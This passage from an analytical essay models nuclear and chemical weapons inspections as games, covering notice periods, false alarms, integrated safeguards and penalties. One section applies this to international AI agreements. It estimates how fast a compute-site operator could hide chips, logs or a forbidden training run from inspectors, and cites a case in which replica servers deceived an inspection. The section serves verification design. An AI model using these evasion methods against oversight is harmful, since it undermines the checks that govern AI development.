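| Chemical plants, Schedule 3 and other chemicals | at least 120 hours |
| Chemical challenge inspection | at least 12 hours before arrival in the country |

Complementary access is an extra right of entry that states grant under an additional protocol to their safeguards agreement. It lets inspectors look for signs of undeclared nuclear activity, including in places outside the usual inspection points.

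The IAEA's model agreement requires the agency, whenever practicable, to tell the state periodically the general periods in which it expects to carry out inspections, even unannounced ones. The state then knows roughly when to expect a visit, but not the day.

Unannounced inspectors don't always get in at once. Switzerland's *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021* (2021) gives a facility two hours after they arrive to let them in.

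The rules for chemical plants keep inspection dates uncertain but limit the number of inspections. The OPCW must choose Schedule 2 plants so that nobody can predict exactly when an inspection will come, but it can inspect each plant at most twice a year under these rules. For Schedule 3 and other chemical plants, a state's yearly limit is three plus 5% of the number of its declared sites, or 20 if that is lower. A state with 100 such sites therefore knows after the eighth inspection that it will have no more of these inspections that year.

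In a challenge inspection, one member state asks the OPCW to investigate a suspected violation in another. The 12 hours' notice covers only the time until the team reaches an agreed point of entry, such as an airport. The host then has up to 108 hours to let the team into the site, so the full delay can be 120 hours, as long as the notice for a routine visit to a Schedule 3 plant. For many declared facilities, tighter limits cut the maximum delay to about 39 hours.

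The host must cover part of this gap by starting to record vehicles leaving the site no later than 12 hours after the team arrives in the country. Up to 24 hours can still pass after the warning without a record. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they can monitor the exits and inspect departing vehicles, but they can't inspect people or their private cars.

The operator may get less notice than its government. *22 USC 6724* requires the US government to pass on the notice of a routine chemical inspection within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. A company committing a violation without the government's knowledge would then have about 42 of the 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant, while a government behind the violation could use all 48.

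### The costs of surprise

Compliant operators also benefit from advance notice. In Singapore, the national authority visits a chemical plant before an inspection to help it prepare. Under *Section 784.4* of the US rules on complementary access, an advance team can help a site identify export-controlled technology and national security information before the IAEA arrives.

States have the right to send escorts with IAEA inspectors, as long as the escorts don't delay them. Foreign inspectors may need visas. In the German stores, 24 hours' notice also gives inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards authority, time to join the visit.

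Safety can require preparation too. Avenhaus and Krieger describe casks of spent fuel about six metres high, with metal seals that inspectors can reach only from a lifting platform. Radiation limits how long anyone should stay near the casks. If inspectors arrive when the platform is out of use or its operators are away, they may have wasted the trip.

Trade secrets are harder to protect when inspectors arrive without warning. Both the IAEA and the OPCW allow managed access, in which the state can limit what inspectors see but must still let them resolve the question that prompted the visit. At a chemical site, the host may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off computers.

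In the 24-hour example, an unannounced visit detects twice as many violations as an announced one, so it is better value if it costs less than twice as much. Even if one unannounced trip in four failed completely, the detection probability would be 60%, compared with 40% for a visit with notice.

### What an AI compute site could hide

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A violation on this scale lasts much longer than any of the notice periods above, but its traces may be gone before inspectors arrive. The times below are order-of-magnitude guesses for an operator that has prepared.

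| Evidence | Time to hide it (conjecture) | What could still reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A forbidden training run in progress | minutes | independent records of power use and network traffic |
| Stored models and data | minutes to hours | digital fingerprints deposited earlier |
| The operator's own logs | minutes to delete, days to forge consistently | earlier declarations, electricity records |
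| A few dozen servers | hours | cameras at the exits |
| Thousands of chips | one day to several days | cameras at the exits, empty racks |
| The building, power supply and cooling | not possible within days | satellite images |

An operator may be able to empty a site of 10,000 chips within a day. At eight chips per server, the site would have 1,250 servers. If a crew needs ten minutes to remove a server, ten crews could remove them all in about 21 hours, provided enough trucks were waiting. A 24-hour warning would then be too long without surveillance of the exits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes joint monitoring of everything that enters and leaves, and says existing fences and cameras are probably sufficient if both sides can use them. It also suggests that inspectors install their own cameras inside, pointed at the chips.

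An operator can also prepare a deception long before any warning. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The alleged scheme used non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for servers already smuggled to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. One defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty, while the company's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

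With replicas already in place, the conspirators would have needed little or no warning. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works and examine its labels for tampering. They also propose requiring a customer to return particular chips at short notice. A customer that had smuggled those chips abroad would have to get them back before the deadline, and that is likely to take longer than putting a sticker on a replica.

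Surprise visits to declared sites don't address the risk that an operator hides a whole site, which it would have to do from the start. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that it would be difficult to conceal a facility with the computing power of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, but that nobody can fully rule it out.

Forbidden workloads are the hardest violations to catch with a surprise visit. An operator could save a forbidden training run and start a permitted one while the inspectors were still at the gate. The two hours that Swiss facilities have after an unannounced arrival would be more than enough. Managed access on the chemical model would make this worse, because it allows a plant to protect secrets by logging off its computers, which hold the main evidence at a compute site.

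A visit could still expose such a run if the operator had already committed to an account of what its chips were doing. Baker and colleagues describe checks that could serve as a mailbox for computing. Inspectors would repeat parts of the declared work on trusted chips and check measurements such as power consumption to see whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. The operator would then have to leave a forbidden run's computing unaccounted for or declare it falsely, and stopping the run when inspectors arrived would not change the earlier records. However, Baker and colleagues expect that violators could probably get around these checks until researchers solve several open problems.

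## Missed violations and false alarms

So far, we have assumed that inspectors raise an alarm only when there is a violation. That is realistic when they count items. But when they measure material, small differences from the plant's records are unavoidable, so they have to decide how large a difference should set off an alarm.

### Where to set the cutoff

Suppose inspectors compare the plutonium in a plant with the plant's records, and their measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 kilograms. The measured shortfall averages zero if nothing is missing and 6 kilograms if the state has taken that much. The bell curves around these two averages overlap, so no cutoff separates them completely.

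| Alarm if the shortfall exceeds | False alarm probability (α) | Chance of missing the theft (β) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 kg | 0.1% | 54% |
| 4.7 kg | 1% | 25% |
| 3.3 kg | 5% | 9% |
| 2.6 kg | 10% | 4% |

Lowering the cutoff from 4.7 to 3.3 kilograms cuts the chance of a miss by almost two-thirds but makes false alarms five times as common. As Avenhaus and Krieger point out, an inspector that wanted no false alarms could never raise an alarm. The inspector needs better measurements, or more of them, to reduce both errors.

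In *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors*, Cogswell and Huber (2021) give a 90% detection probability and a 5% false alarm probability as safeguards practice. They propose checking, without going on board, that a nuclear submarine still has its reactor. A detector at the berth would pick up antineutrinos, particles that a reactor's fuel keeps emitting after shutdown. They calculate that a detector of about 100 kilograms would meet both targets.

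### The violation that is hardest to detect

An inspectee that decides to violate will prefer the method that the test is least likely to reveal. For instance, the submarine's owner could moor a second submarine alongside, so that the detector picks up its reactor in place of the missing one. The owner might also want to vary the detector's distance to conceal how far the submarine had travelled. Cogswell and Huber find that inspectors would need a detector of one to two tons if the owner could do both.

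For any given α, this is a zero-sum game in which the inspector picks a test to make β small and the inspectee picks a violation to make β large. The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics gives the inspector's best reply to a particular violation. The inspector calculates how probable its measurements would be if that violation had occurred, divides by how probable they would be if the site had complied, and raises an alarm when the ratio exceeds a cutoff. No other test with the same α detects that violation more often. In equilibrium, the inspector uses the best test against the inspectee's violation, and the inspectee chooses the violation that this test is least likely to detect.

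Avenhaus and colleagues solve this game for material accountancy. A small example shows how it works. Suppose the state has two months in which to take its 6 kilograms, and inspectors measure the losses in each month separately, with a standard deviation of 2 kilograms each time. They accept a total false alarm probability of 5% over the two months. Their chance of detecting the theft is then:

| | State takes 6 kg in one month | State takes 3 kg in each month |
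|---|---|---|
| **Inspectors test each month separately** | 86% | 54% |
| **Inspectors test the two-month total** | 68% | 68% |

If inspectors test each month separately, the state should split the theft between months. By the lemma, the best test against an even split adds the two shortfalls, which raises the chance of detection from 54% to 68%. Once inspectors look only at the total, the state gains nothing by changing its timing, so neither side has a reason to switch. Inspectors give up an 86% chance of catching a state that takes everything at once, but a strategic state wouldn't do that. They also don't need to know how much the state wants to steal, because the cutoff for the total depends only on α and the measurement errors.

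This solution ignores how long detection takes. Zamir (1993), in *Game-Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, calls this the static game, in which the operator settles its whole diversion plan in advance. Avenhaus and Okada conclude that if time doesn't matter, the overall probabilities of the two errors are enough to determine the inspector's test. If time does matter, waiting for the two-month total has a drawback, because a state that took everything it planned to divert in the first month would have an extra month to use it.

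### What false alarms do to deterrence

Let f be the cost of a false alarm to a compliant site, for example in lost production while inspectors investigate. The site's payoff from complying is then no longer zero. If the inspector visits with probability p, the site loses pαf on average. Violating still pays g − p(1 − β)(g + b), so the inspectee complies if this is no more than −pαf. That gives a new condition for deterrence:

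p ≥ g/[(1 − β)(g + b) − αf]

False alarms reduce the reward for complying, so the inspector has to visit more often to compensate. If the right-hand side is above 1, or the expression in square brackets is not positive, no rate of visits is enough to deter violations. Avenhaus derived the same condition for an inspector that always visits.

The correction is usually small. In the example with a gain of 10, a penalty of 90 and one missed violation in five, the inspector must visit with a probability of 12.5% if there are no false alarms. If α is 5% and a false alarm costs the site 20, the required probability rises to 12.7%. Even if a false alarm cost as much as being caught, it would rise only to 13.2%.

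A more sensitive test can therefore reduce the number of visits needed, despite its false alarms. In the plutonium example, with the same stakes and false alarms that cost 20, a cutoff of 4.7 kilograms requires a visit probability of 13.4%. Lowering the cutoff to 3.3 kilograms reduces that probability to 11.1%.

Avenhaus and Krieger note that in practice people usually set α by convention, at 1% or 5%. A conventional value can fail to deter. Suppose the state wants only 3 kilograms, the penalty equals the gain, and the state loses half as much from a false alarm. With α at 5%, inspectors who came every time would detect 44% of thefts, but deterrence requires just over 51%. Raising α to 7.3% would raise detection to 52%, which is barely enough. Avenhaus shows that an inspector that announces α in advance should choose the lowest value that deters, here 7.3%, because a higher one would only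 add false alarms.

False alarms also cost the inspector something. If both sides choose at once, this has the same effect as making visits more expensive. In the earlier example, where a visit costs 1 unit and a catch is worth 25, the inspectee violates 5% of the time. If α is 5% and each false alarm costs the inspector 20 units, that rises to 9.5%. The inspector could avoid this increase by committing to published odds.

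### Two unannounced visits a year

In 2011 Avenhaus and Krieger asked whether false alarms matter for the timing of visits. They added false alarms to the game with two visits and a year-end check, in which the inspectee can start a violation right after a visit. Here g stands for the gain from a violation that lasts all year. Avenhaus and Krieger proved that complying is an equilibrium strategy if

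b ≥ [g + (3 − β)αf]/(3 − 2β)

as long as α + β is less than 1. Without false alarms, the right-hand side is g/(3 − 2β), which is what a violator would earn during the expected detection time.

Their numerical example has a penalty of 0.75g, β = 0.5 and αf = 0.1g. The penalty must then be at least 1.25g/2, or 0.625g. The 2011 paper gives 0.575g because of an arithmetic error, but their later book has the correct figure. The penalty of 0.75g exceeds both figures.

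In this example, false alarms raise the minimum penalty by a quarter and move the visits in the solution from the end of March and the end of June to the end of February and the middle of May. But the example assumes a great many false alarms. If the site loses less from a false alarm than from being caught, as the later book assumes, the example requires α above 13%. With α at 1% and a loss of a tenth of g per false alarm, the minimum penalty rises only from 0.5g to 0.50125g, and each visit moves by less than half a day. Avenhaus and Krieger expect αf to be very small in practice. They conclude that false alarms may cause technical and organisational problems, but that inspectors can ignore them when planning visits.

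Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, found another way false alarms can help a violator. They studied a single visit that the operator doesn't notice unless it leads to an alarm. After a false alarm, the operator knows that the inspector has used its only visit and starts violating at once. This effect is also small if false alarms are rare. If visits never miss a violation, a false alarm probability of 5% adds a day and a half to the average violation of 4.4 months in Diamond's game. If every visit to a compliant site set off an alarm, a violation would last six months, as it does when the operator can see the visit.

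Ignoring false alarms is riskier when the test is poor. Avenhaus and Krieger's book has an example in which visits miss 80% of violations and α is 5%. A year-long violation is worth 110 to the site, the penalty is 20, and the site loses 10 from a false alarm. If there were no false alarms, 23 visits a year would deter a violation, but with them no number of visits is enough, because each extra visit also adds to a compliant site's expected loss. If visits missed only 50% of violations, 11 a year would be enough, or nine without false alarms.

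### When most alarms are false

A false alarm probability can hardly affect one site's incentives and still produce many false alarms across all sites. Suppose an inspector visits each of 200 sites four times a year, and α is 1% per visit. If every site complies, the inspector can expect eight false alarms a year. Over ten years, a site that never breaks the rule has about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm.

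Now suppose that one of the 200 sites is violating and that a visit misses the violation one time in five. When a visit sets off an alarm, the chance that it is a true one is

(0.005 × 0.8)/(0.005 × 0.8 + 0.995 × 0.01) ≈ 29%

Over a whole year, an even smaller share of the alarms would be true, because the first true alarm would presumably end the violation. The inspector would have about one true alarm and eight false ones.

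The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how many sites violate, which the inspector doesn't know. If one site in 20 were violating, 81% of alarms would be true. If the visits deterred everyone, every alarm would be false, so a successful inspection programme could appear to do nothing but accuse innocent sites.

### Following up an alarm

Inspectors should therefore check again after an alarm before accusing a site. Suppose they repeat the measurement and accuse the site only if the second result agrees. If the second measurement has the same error probabilities as the first and its errors are independent, false accusations across the 200 sites fall from eight a year to about one in 12 years. With one violating site in 200, 97% of accusations would be correct.

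The second check also gives a violator another chance to escape detection. If each check detects 80% of violations, the two together detect only 64%, and the visit probability needed in the standard example rises from 12.5% to 15.6%. A better follow-up would be more thorough than the original visit, for instance by measuring every container instead of a sample. If the follow-up detected 95% of violations, the required visit probability would be 13.2%.

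Repeating a measurement on the same faulty scale would probably repeat the error, so inspectors should use a different instrument. They also need to seal the area or stay on site until they finish the second check. Otherwise a violator could put the missing material back between checks, and the true alarm would look false.

### Blaming a malfunction

Avenhaus and Krieger, like Rothenstein and Zamir, assume that an investigation always settles whether an alarm was true. If it doesn't, a violator can claim that the equipment malfunctioned. If this excuse works half the time, it halves the detection probability and doubles the number of visits the inspector needs, just as a 24-hour warning did in the last section. With the same stakes, the losses that false alarms cause compliant sites never had nearly as large an effect.

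The inspector could reject every excuse, but with 200 compliant sites it would then make eight wrongful accusations a year, which few governments would tolerate for long.

Writers on AI verification warn of the same problem. At an AI compute site, inspectors might compare a digital fingerprint of some data with one the operator deposited earlier. A mismatch could mean that the operator changed the data to hide a forbidden training run, but it could also mean that a cosmic ray flipped a bit in the computer's memory or that the checking software mishandled an unusual case. These writers recommend testing the equipment before an agreement takes effect to learn which faults are normal. They also recommend that the parties agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, ending in a finding of either technical error or cheating.

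An operator might let its equipment fail often so that it has an excuse for later alarms. An agreed limit on faults would make this harder, such as a rule that two alarms at the same site within a year automatically lead to a full investigation. With four visits a year and α at 1%, a compliant site would have a 0.06% chance of reaching this limit, while a site that violated all year would have a 97% chance if each visit were 80% likely to detect the violation. The rule would be too slow for a violation that lasts only a month or two. The 0.06% figure also assumes that false alarms at a site are independent, but a single faulty sensor could cause both, so inspectors should replace the sensor after the first alarm.

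## How the IAEA cut routine visits in exchange for broader information

The visits discussed so far all go to sites that the inspectee declared. Iraq showed in 1991 that a state can keep its declared sites in good order while working towards a bomb elsewhere. The IAEA responded by collecting much more information about each state's whole nuclear programme. Where the agency finds nothing suspicious in this information, it now makes far fewer routine visits.

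### Iraq's two routes to a bomb

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared material, most of it fuel for research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They found nothing missing. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and in 1991 they uncovered a large uranium enrichment programme that Iraq had never declared. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover. More frequent routine visits would not have exposed the programme, because they checked only declared material.

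Iraq's second route to a bomb was its declared fuel. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract enough highly enriched uranium from this fuel for a single bomb. The war ended the programme, and inspectors later accounted for the fuel. Routine visits did matter here, because Iraq would have had to remove the uranium from a place where inspectors counted it.

Evidence of undeclared nuclear work in North Korea also emerged in the early 1990s. An IAEA working group divided the possible remedies into those the agency could use immediately and those that required new legal rights.

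### The Additional Protocol and the broader conclusion

The new rights went into the Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in May 1997. States that accept it must report on their uranium mines, nuclear research, imports and exports, and plans for nuclear energy, and must grant inspectors complementary access. The agency compares these reports with other evidence. In 2025 it collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, Xinhua reports.

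Without the protocol, the IAEA's yearly finding for a state covers only the nuclear material that the state has declared. The protocol lets the agency work towards the broader conclusion that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. To reach it, the agency must find no sign that the state has diverted declared material or has undeclared material or activities. The evaluation usually takes several years and requires more inspection work than before.

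A state with the broader conclusion can move to integrated safeguards, in which the IAEA combines all its measures and makes fewer routine visits. The first states did so in 2001. By 2022 the agency was applying integrated safeguards in 69 of the 70 states with the broader conclusion.

Money was another reason for the change. In 1985 the largest contributors to the United Nations called for the IAEA's budget to grow no faster than inflation, and the budget has outpaced inflation only a few times since. Meanwhile, the number of nuclear facilities and the amount of material under safeguards have kept growing.

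### Why information can replace visits

Used reactor fuel can't be used in a nuclear bomb until a reprocessing plant has separated the plutonium. A state that has declared no such plant would need a hidden one. Let w be the probability that the IAEA uses its wider information to find the hidden plant before the state finishes its bomb.

A state that takes fuel from a store and gets past the visits is then no longer sure of the gain g. It still loses b with probability w, so the stolen fuel is worth an average of

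(1 − w)g − wb

With this amount in place of g, the condition for deterrence from the single-visit model becomes

p(1 − β) ≥ (t − w)/(1 − w)

where t is the old threshold, g/(g + b). If w is at least as large as t, the state complies even if nobody visits the store.

Suppose the gain is 20 and the penalty is 80, so the threshold t is 20%, and visits miss one violation in five. Without wider information, the inspector has to visit with a probability of 25%. If there is a 10% chance that the information exposes the hidden plant, the stolen fuel is worth 10 to the state instead of 20. The threshold drops to 11.1%, and the required visit probability drops to 13.9%.

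The longer the secret work takes, the more chances there are to discover it. The next table assumes the same stakes and a 5% chance of discovery in each year of secret work.

| Years of secret work | Chance that information exposes it (w) | Visit probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 5% | 19.7% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 14.2% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 0% |

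A state that already has separated plutonium, or a declared plant for producing it, belongs near the top of the table. It would have little left to do in secret, so the inspector can't safely cut visits there.

A state could also avoid its declared sites altogether, as Iraq did with its enrichment programme. Its chance of being caught then depends only on w. If w is 10%, the state can expect to gain 10 from such a programme, however often inspectors visit its declared stores. Raising w to 20% would deter both the hidden programme and the theft from a store, which is the best argument for moving money from visits to information.

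The formula is weak because it depends on w, which nobody knows. Suppose the inspector believes w is 10% and visits with a probability of 13.9%, but w is really 2%. The overall chance of catching a theft from the store is then about 13%, well short of the 20% needed, and the state can expect to gain 7 by stealing fuel. The formula also assumes that the visits and the wider information fail independently. A government that is good at hiding a plant from satellites may also be good at deceiving the inspectors who visit its stores.

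### The new visit rates

Integrated safeguards lengthened the timeliness goal for used fuel at nuclear power plants from three months to a year, so the IAEA could drop the quarterly inspections that the old goal had required. Cooley and colleagues estimated in 2022 that this had saved several hundred days of inspection at light-water reactors, the most common type.

Avenhaus and Krieger describe the plans for Germany in 2010. Each of the country's stores for used fuel had one thorough inventory check and three routine visits a year. The IAEA proposed to keep the yearly check but replace the three visits with a 20% chance of one random visit. Each store would then average 1.2 IAEA visits a year instead of four, a 70% reduction. At a plant in Lingen that makes reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium, one or two extra visits a year would replace the visits made every six to eight weeks.

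| Site | Earlier IAEA visits per year | Under integrated safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor, checks on used fuel | 4 | 1 | 75% |
| German store for used fuel | 4 | 1.2 on average | 70% |
| Lingen fuel plant | about 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 | 60–80% |

Euratom, the European safeguards authority, would still have inspected the German stores. It planned to join the yearly check and make one interim visit of its own to each store, unannounced or at short notice. That brings the average to 2.2 visits a year.

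A 20% chance of a visit gives a much smaller chance of detection, because inspectors may not have time to check every seal. Their main task on a routine visit is to check the seals on a random sample of casks. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, each seal takes about five minutes, and a one-day visit may leave only two to three hours for the work, enough for 24 to 36 seals. A single cask holds far more plutonium than a bomb requires, so a state might need to break only one seal. In a store with 100 casks, visiting inspectors would have a 24% to 36% chance of checking the broken one. With a 20% chance of a visit, the chance of finding it is 5% to 7% a year, not counting the yearly inventory check.

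Cameras and newer electronic seals can improve on this. Inspectors could read the seals from outside the storage hall and so check many more of them in a day.

### How many days the IAEA saved

The IAEA measures its work in person-days of inspection, each a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for up to eight hours. Time that analysts spend at headquarters does not count, so reviewing an hour of camera footage in Vienna looks like a saving even if the review takes as long as before.

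In an early estimate from 2004, Xerri and Nackaerts put the saving at about 5% of all inspection days, and about 20% of those at reactors and low-enriched fuel plants.

A linear regression on the IAEA's published totals from 1980 to 2022 gives a much larger figure. Each additional state under integrated safeguards is associated with about 176 fewer inspection days a year. The regression controls for the amount of nuclear material, the numbers of facilities, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and Additional Protocols, remote data connections, voluntary contributions from member states, and the passage of time. Each additional state with an Additional Protocol is associated with an increase of similar size, which is consistent with the extra work the IAEA must do before it can draw the broader conclusion.

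The figure of 176 days is hard to take literally. Across 69 states, it would mean that integrated safeguards save about 12,100 days a year. Inspectors spent about 15,000 days in the field in 2021, based on the 2,136 days they spent in quarantine because of the COVID-19 pandemic, which made up a little over 14% of the total. If the figure were right, the IAEA would have needed some 80% more days without integrated safeguards, even though some of the 69 states have hardly any nuclear material to inspect.

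A more likely explanation is that the regression can't separate the causes, because it has only 43 yearly observations and most of its variables grew over the same decades. The data are also worldwide totals, so they can't show whether inspection days fell in the states that moved to integrated safeguards.

Other results from the same data support this caution. Integrated safeguards have no statistically significant effect when the regression uses the number of inspections instead of inspection days. An effect of about ten fewer inspections per state appears only if the regression leaves out the growth in material, facilities and Additional Protocols. More remote data connections are also associated with more inspection days, although the IAEA estimated that remote monitoring saved 277 days in 2010. The regression supports the view that integrated safeguards save work, but the changes at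 individual sites are better evidence of how much.

The IAEA's total workload did not fall. Inspection days rose unevenly over the period, and the number of inspections levelled off in the mid-2000s. Integrated safeguards seem to have slowed that growth and freed inspectors for other tasks. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, required an office of more than 250 people, most of whom came from elsewhere in the safeguards department.

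The IAEA could probably cut only a few more routine visits, but the savings would be worth having. In 2022, 37 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol but were not under integrated safeguards. Of these, 26 had little or no nuclear material, so the IAEA had few visits to cut there. Most of the possible savings were in the other 11.

### Setting random visits by deterrence

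The leadership game that Kumakura proposed for Japanese fuel plants would make a similar change. The plants handle low-enriched uranium, which can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment, and the IAEA was giving more attention to plutonium plants and undeclared activities.

Kumakura proposed adjusting the number of visits using the inspector leadership game, in which the inspector announces its visit probabilities first. The inspector would then plan enough visits to deter a violation, instead of enough to cover a given share of the material.

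The sampling rule can require many more visits than deterrence does. Suppose each drum of uranium stays at a plant for 30 days, visits come at random moments, and a visit exposes any false drum that is there. If the sampling rule requires a 50% chance that a visit falls during a drum's stay, the plant needs an average of 8.4 visits a year. If the penalty is four times the gain, deterrence requires only a 20% chance, or 2.7 visits a year. If wider information also has a 10% chance of exposing the hidden enrichment plant, 1.4 visits a year are enough.

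Inspectors can apply the sampling rule without knowing what a violation is worth to the state. This is a practical advantage because, as Avenhaus and Krieger note, practitioners have not yet estimated these payoffs. In the example, if an inspector assumed that the penalty was four times the gain when the two were actually equal, they would make 2.7 visits a year, but deterrence would require 8.4 before allowing for wider information.

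### Slower detection

With fewer visits, a theft from a declared store goes unnoticed for longer. The following table gives the average delay before detection for a theft that starts just after the yearly check at a German store. These averages hold if the random visit is equally likely on any day of the year, the yearly check always finds the theft, and Euratom's own visit doesn't help detect it.

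| Chance that a visit misses the theft (β) | Three quarterly visits | 20% chance of one random visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 months | 10.8 months |
| 0.5 | 5.6 months | 11.4 months |
| 0.7 | 7.6 months | 11.6 months |

The last row is close to the example with 100 casks, in which a visit checks about 30 seals. The old schedule would therefore detect violations more slowly than one might expect from quarterly visits, but the new one relies almost entirely on the yearly check to detect them.

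The critical time matters more when the stolen fuel is meant for a bomb. Used fuel takes one to three months to convert. Under the new schedule, the chance that a random visit detects the theft within three months is 5% if visits never miss, and 1.5% if they miss 70% of thefts. A 1.5% chance would deter the theft on its own only if the penalty were about 66 times the gain. Visits add very little deterrence in this case, so with a penalty of four times the gain, the IAEA's wider information would still need an almost 19% chance of exposing the hidden reprocessing plant to deter the theft.

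The IAEA's case for the longer goal depends on the broader conclusion. The conversion time of one to three months assumes the state already has every plant it needs. If the agency has good reason to believe there is no hidden reprocessing plant, it can expect that a state would need more than three months to turn stolen used fuel into bomb parts.

But a state that planned ahead would build the plant before stealing the fuel. The conversion time would then be as short as before, and a yearly check could easily come too late. The years of construction help the inspector only if someone notices the plant while it is being built, so a reply based on the broader conclusion depends on how well the IAEA can find hidden plants.

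### Judging a whole state

This ability is difficult to test. The broader conclusion means that the IAEA has looked for signs of undeclared activity and found none, but it would also find none if a state had hidden its plant well. The agency would then cut its visits in one of the few places where they were needed. A government that intended to cheat would therefore have a reason to earn the broader conclusion first.

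Integrated safeguards give a state something to lose, since the IAEA can withdraw the conclusion and return to more frequent visits. But a few extra inspections are a small penalty compared with the other consequences of being caught with a weapons programme.

Some member states had a different objection, over the IAEA's move to plan its work for each state as a whole instead of applying the same checklist to every facility of a given type. The agency called this the state-level concept. At the General Conference in 2012, Russia and several other states complained that the agency's staff were changing the system without proper approval. They feared that visit rates would depend on political judgements about governments and on intelligence from rival states. The Director General responded with a report in 2013 and, when that did not satisfy the critics, a much longer document in 2014 that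 gave assurances about the concept's legal basis and the kinds of information the agency would use.

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how the method now works for states with the broader conclusion:

1. A group of IAEA staff works out the routes by which the state could acquire material for a bomb, including routes that combine declared sites with hidden plants.
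2. The group estimates how long each route would take. Two years or less counts as near term, two to five years as medium term, and anything longer as long term.
3. It sets a detection goal for each route. Short routes, and those that involve separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium or the plants that make them, get higher goals.
4. It divides each goal into targets for detecting the individual steps, such as a theft of used fuel or the construction of a hidden plant.
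5. It chooses the visits and other measures that will meet these targets, and decides how often to use them.

To keep the estimates consistent, the agency uses a model of a hidden plant with standard processing times. Experts from the European Commission and 13 countries, including Russia, helped draw it up.

The IAEA says the method gives it no new rights and places no new obligations on states. It bases the detection goals for a state on that state's technical capabilities, its safeguards agreement and the conclusion the agency has drawn about the state. The agency says this lets it distinguish between states without discriminating. Senior managers review each plan, and the agency consults the state about the visits.

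In terms of the inspection game, the IAEA lets visit rates vary with the length of a state's route to a bomb but doesn't estimate how much each government wants one. This avoids the awkwardness of ranking governments by how much the inspector distrusts them. But two states with the same technology and legal status get similar treatment, even if one has far more to gain from cheating.

The replies address fairness better than accuracy. The IAEA reports that the revised procedure gives consistent, reproducible results, but two groups of analysts could agree on a plan and both overestimate the chance of finding a hidden plant.

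The revised procedure has hardly changed the number of visits. By June 2025, the IAEA had applied it to 45 states. The expected number of field activities per year stayed the same or fell in almost all of them and rose slightly in a few. The large cuts had come earlier, with the move to integrated safeguards. The agency now expects to rely more on technology and on better ways of choosing visits at random.

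### The exchange in 2026

The number of states that qualify for fewer visits has stopped growing, at least for now. For 2024, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 61 with an Additional Protocol. For 2025, it again drew the conclusion for 75 states, while the number still under evaluation rose to 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Another 47 states with safeguards agreements had no Additional Protocol in force in June 2025.

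The IAEA cannot expect much more money to speed up these evaluations. Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, quotes Massimo Aparo, the head of its safeguards department, who says the agency's work is more complex and its finances more strained than ever. The agency has to spend extra days evaluating a state before it can reach the broader conclusion and reduce the time it spends there. Strained finances therefore make the conclusion harder to reach just when the savings would be most useful.

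A state can also lose the conclusion without doing anything wrong. According to the European Union, the IAEA was again unable to draw it for Ukraine because the war prevented inspectors from verifying some of the declared material. The agency found nothing there to suggest a weapons programme. In Iran, the agency could not reach even the narrower conclusion for material previously declared at several facilities. Satellite images and reports can justify fewer visits to a storage site, but inspectors still need access to count the material.

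## Penalties and whether they are applied

In the models so far, a violator loses b as soon as inspectors catch it. Real inspectors can rarely punish violators themselves. The IAEA can report a state, but other governments decide whether to impose a penalty, and they may take years. So b is an expected loss, which depends on how likely a penalty is after a finding, how severe it is and how long it takes.

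### Severe but unlikely penalties

Let L be what the violator would lose if the penalty came, compared with having complied, and let z be the probability that a finding leads to the penalty. If nobody acts on the finding, the violator keeps its gain g. Its average loss when caught is then

b = zL − (1 − z)g

Putting this into the single-visit model gives a new condition for deterrence:

p(1 − β)z ≥ g/(g + L)

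The three probabilities on the left are multiplied together, so halving the chance of a penalty weakens deterrence as much as halving the chance that a visit detects the violation. The next table uses the earlier example, in which the gain is 10 and visits miss one violation in five.

| Penalty (L) | Average loss when caught (b) | Visit probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90, always imposed | 90 | 12.5% |
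| 30, always imposed | 30 | 31.3% |
| 90, imposed one time in five | 10 | 62.5% |
| 90, imposed one time in five, three years late | 1.2 | no rate is enough |

A penalty of 30 that always follows a finding deters violations with half as many visits as a penalty of 90 that follows only one finding in five. The larger penalty would have to be 190, not 90, to deter equally well. Even if a caught violator always lost its gain, the penalty of 90 would require a visit probability of 45%.

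In the last row, each year of delay reduces the weight the violator gives the penalty by a fifth, so a loss of 90 in three years counts as 46 today. The average loss is then 1.2, which is below this example's minimum penalty of a quarter of the gain.

### Iklé's question

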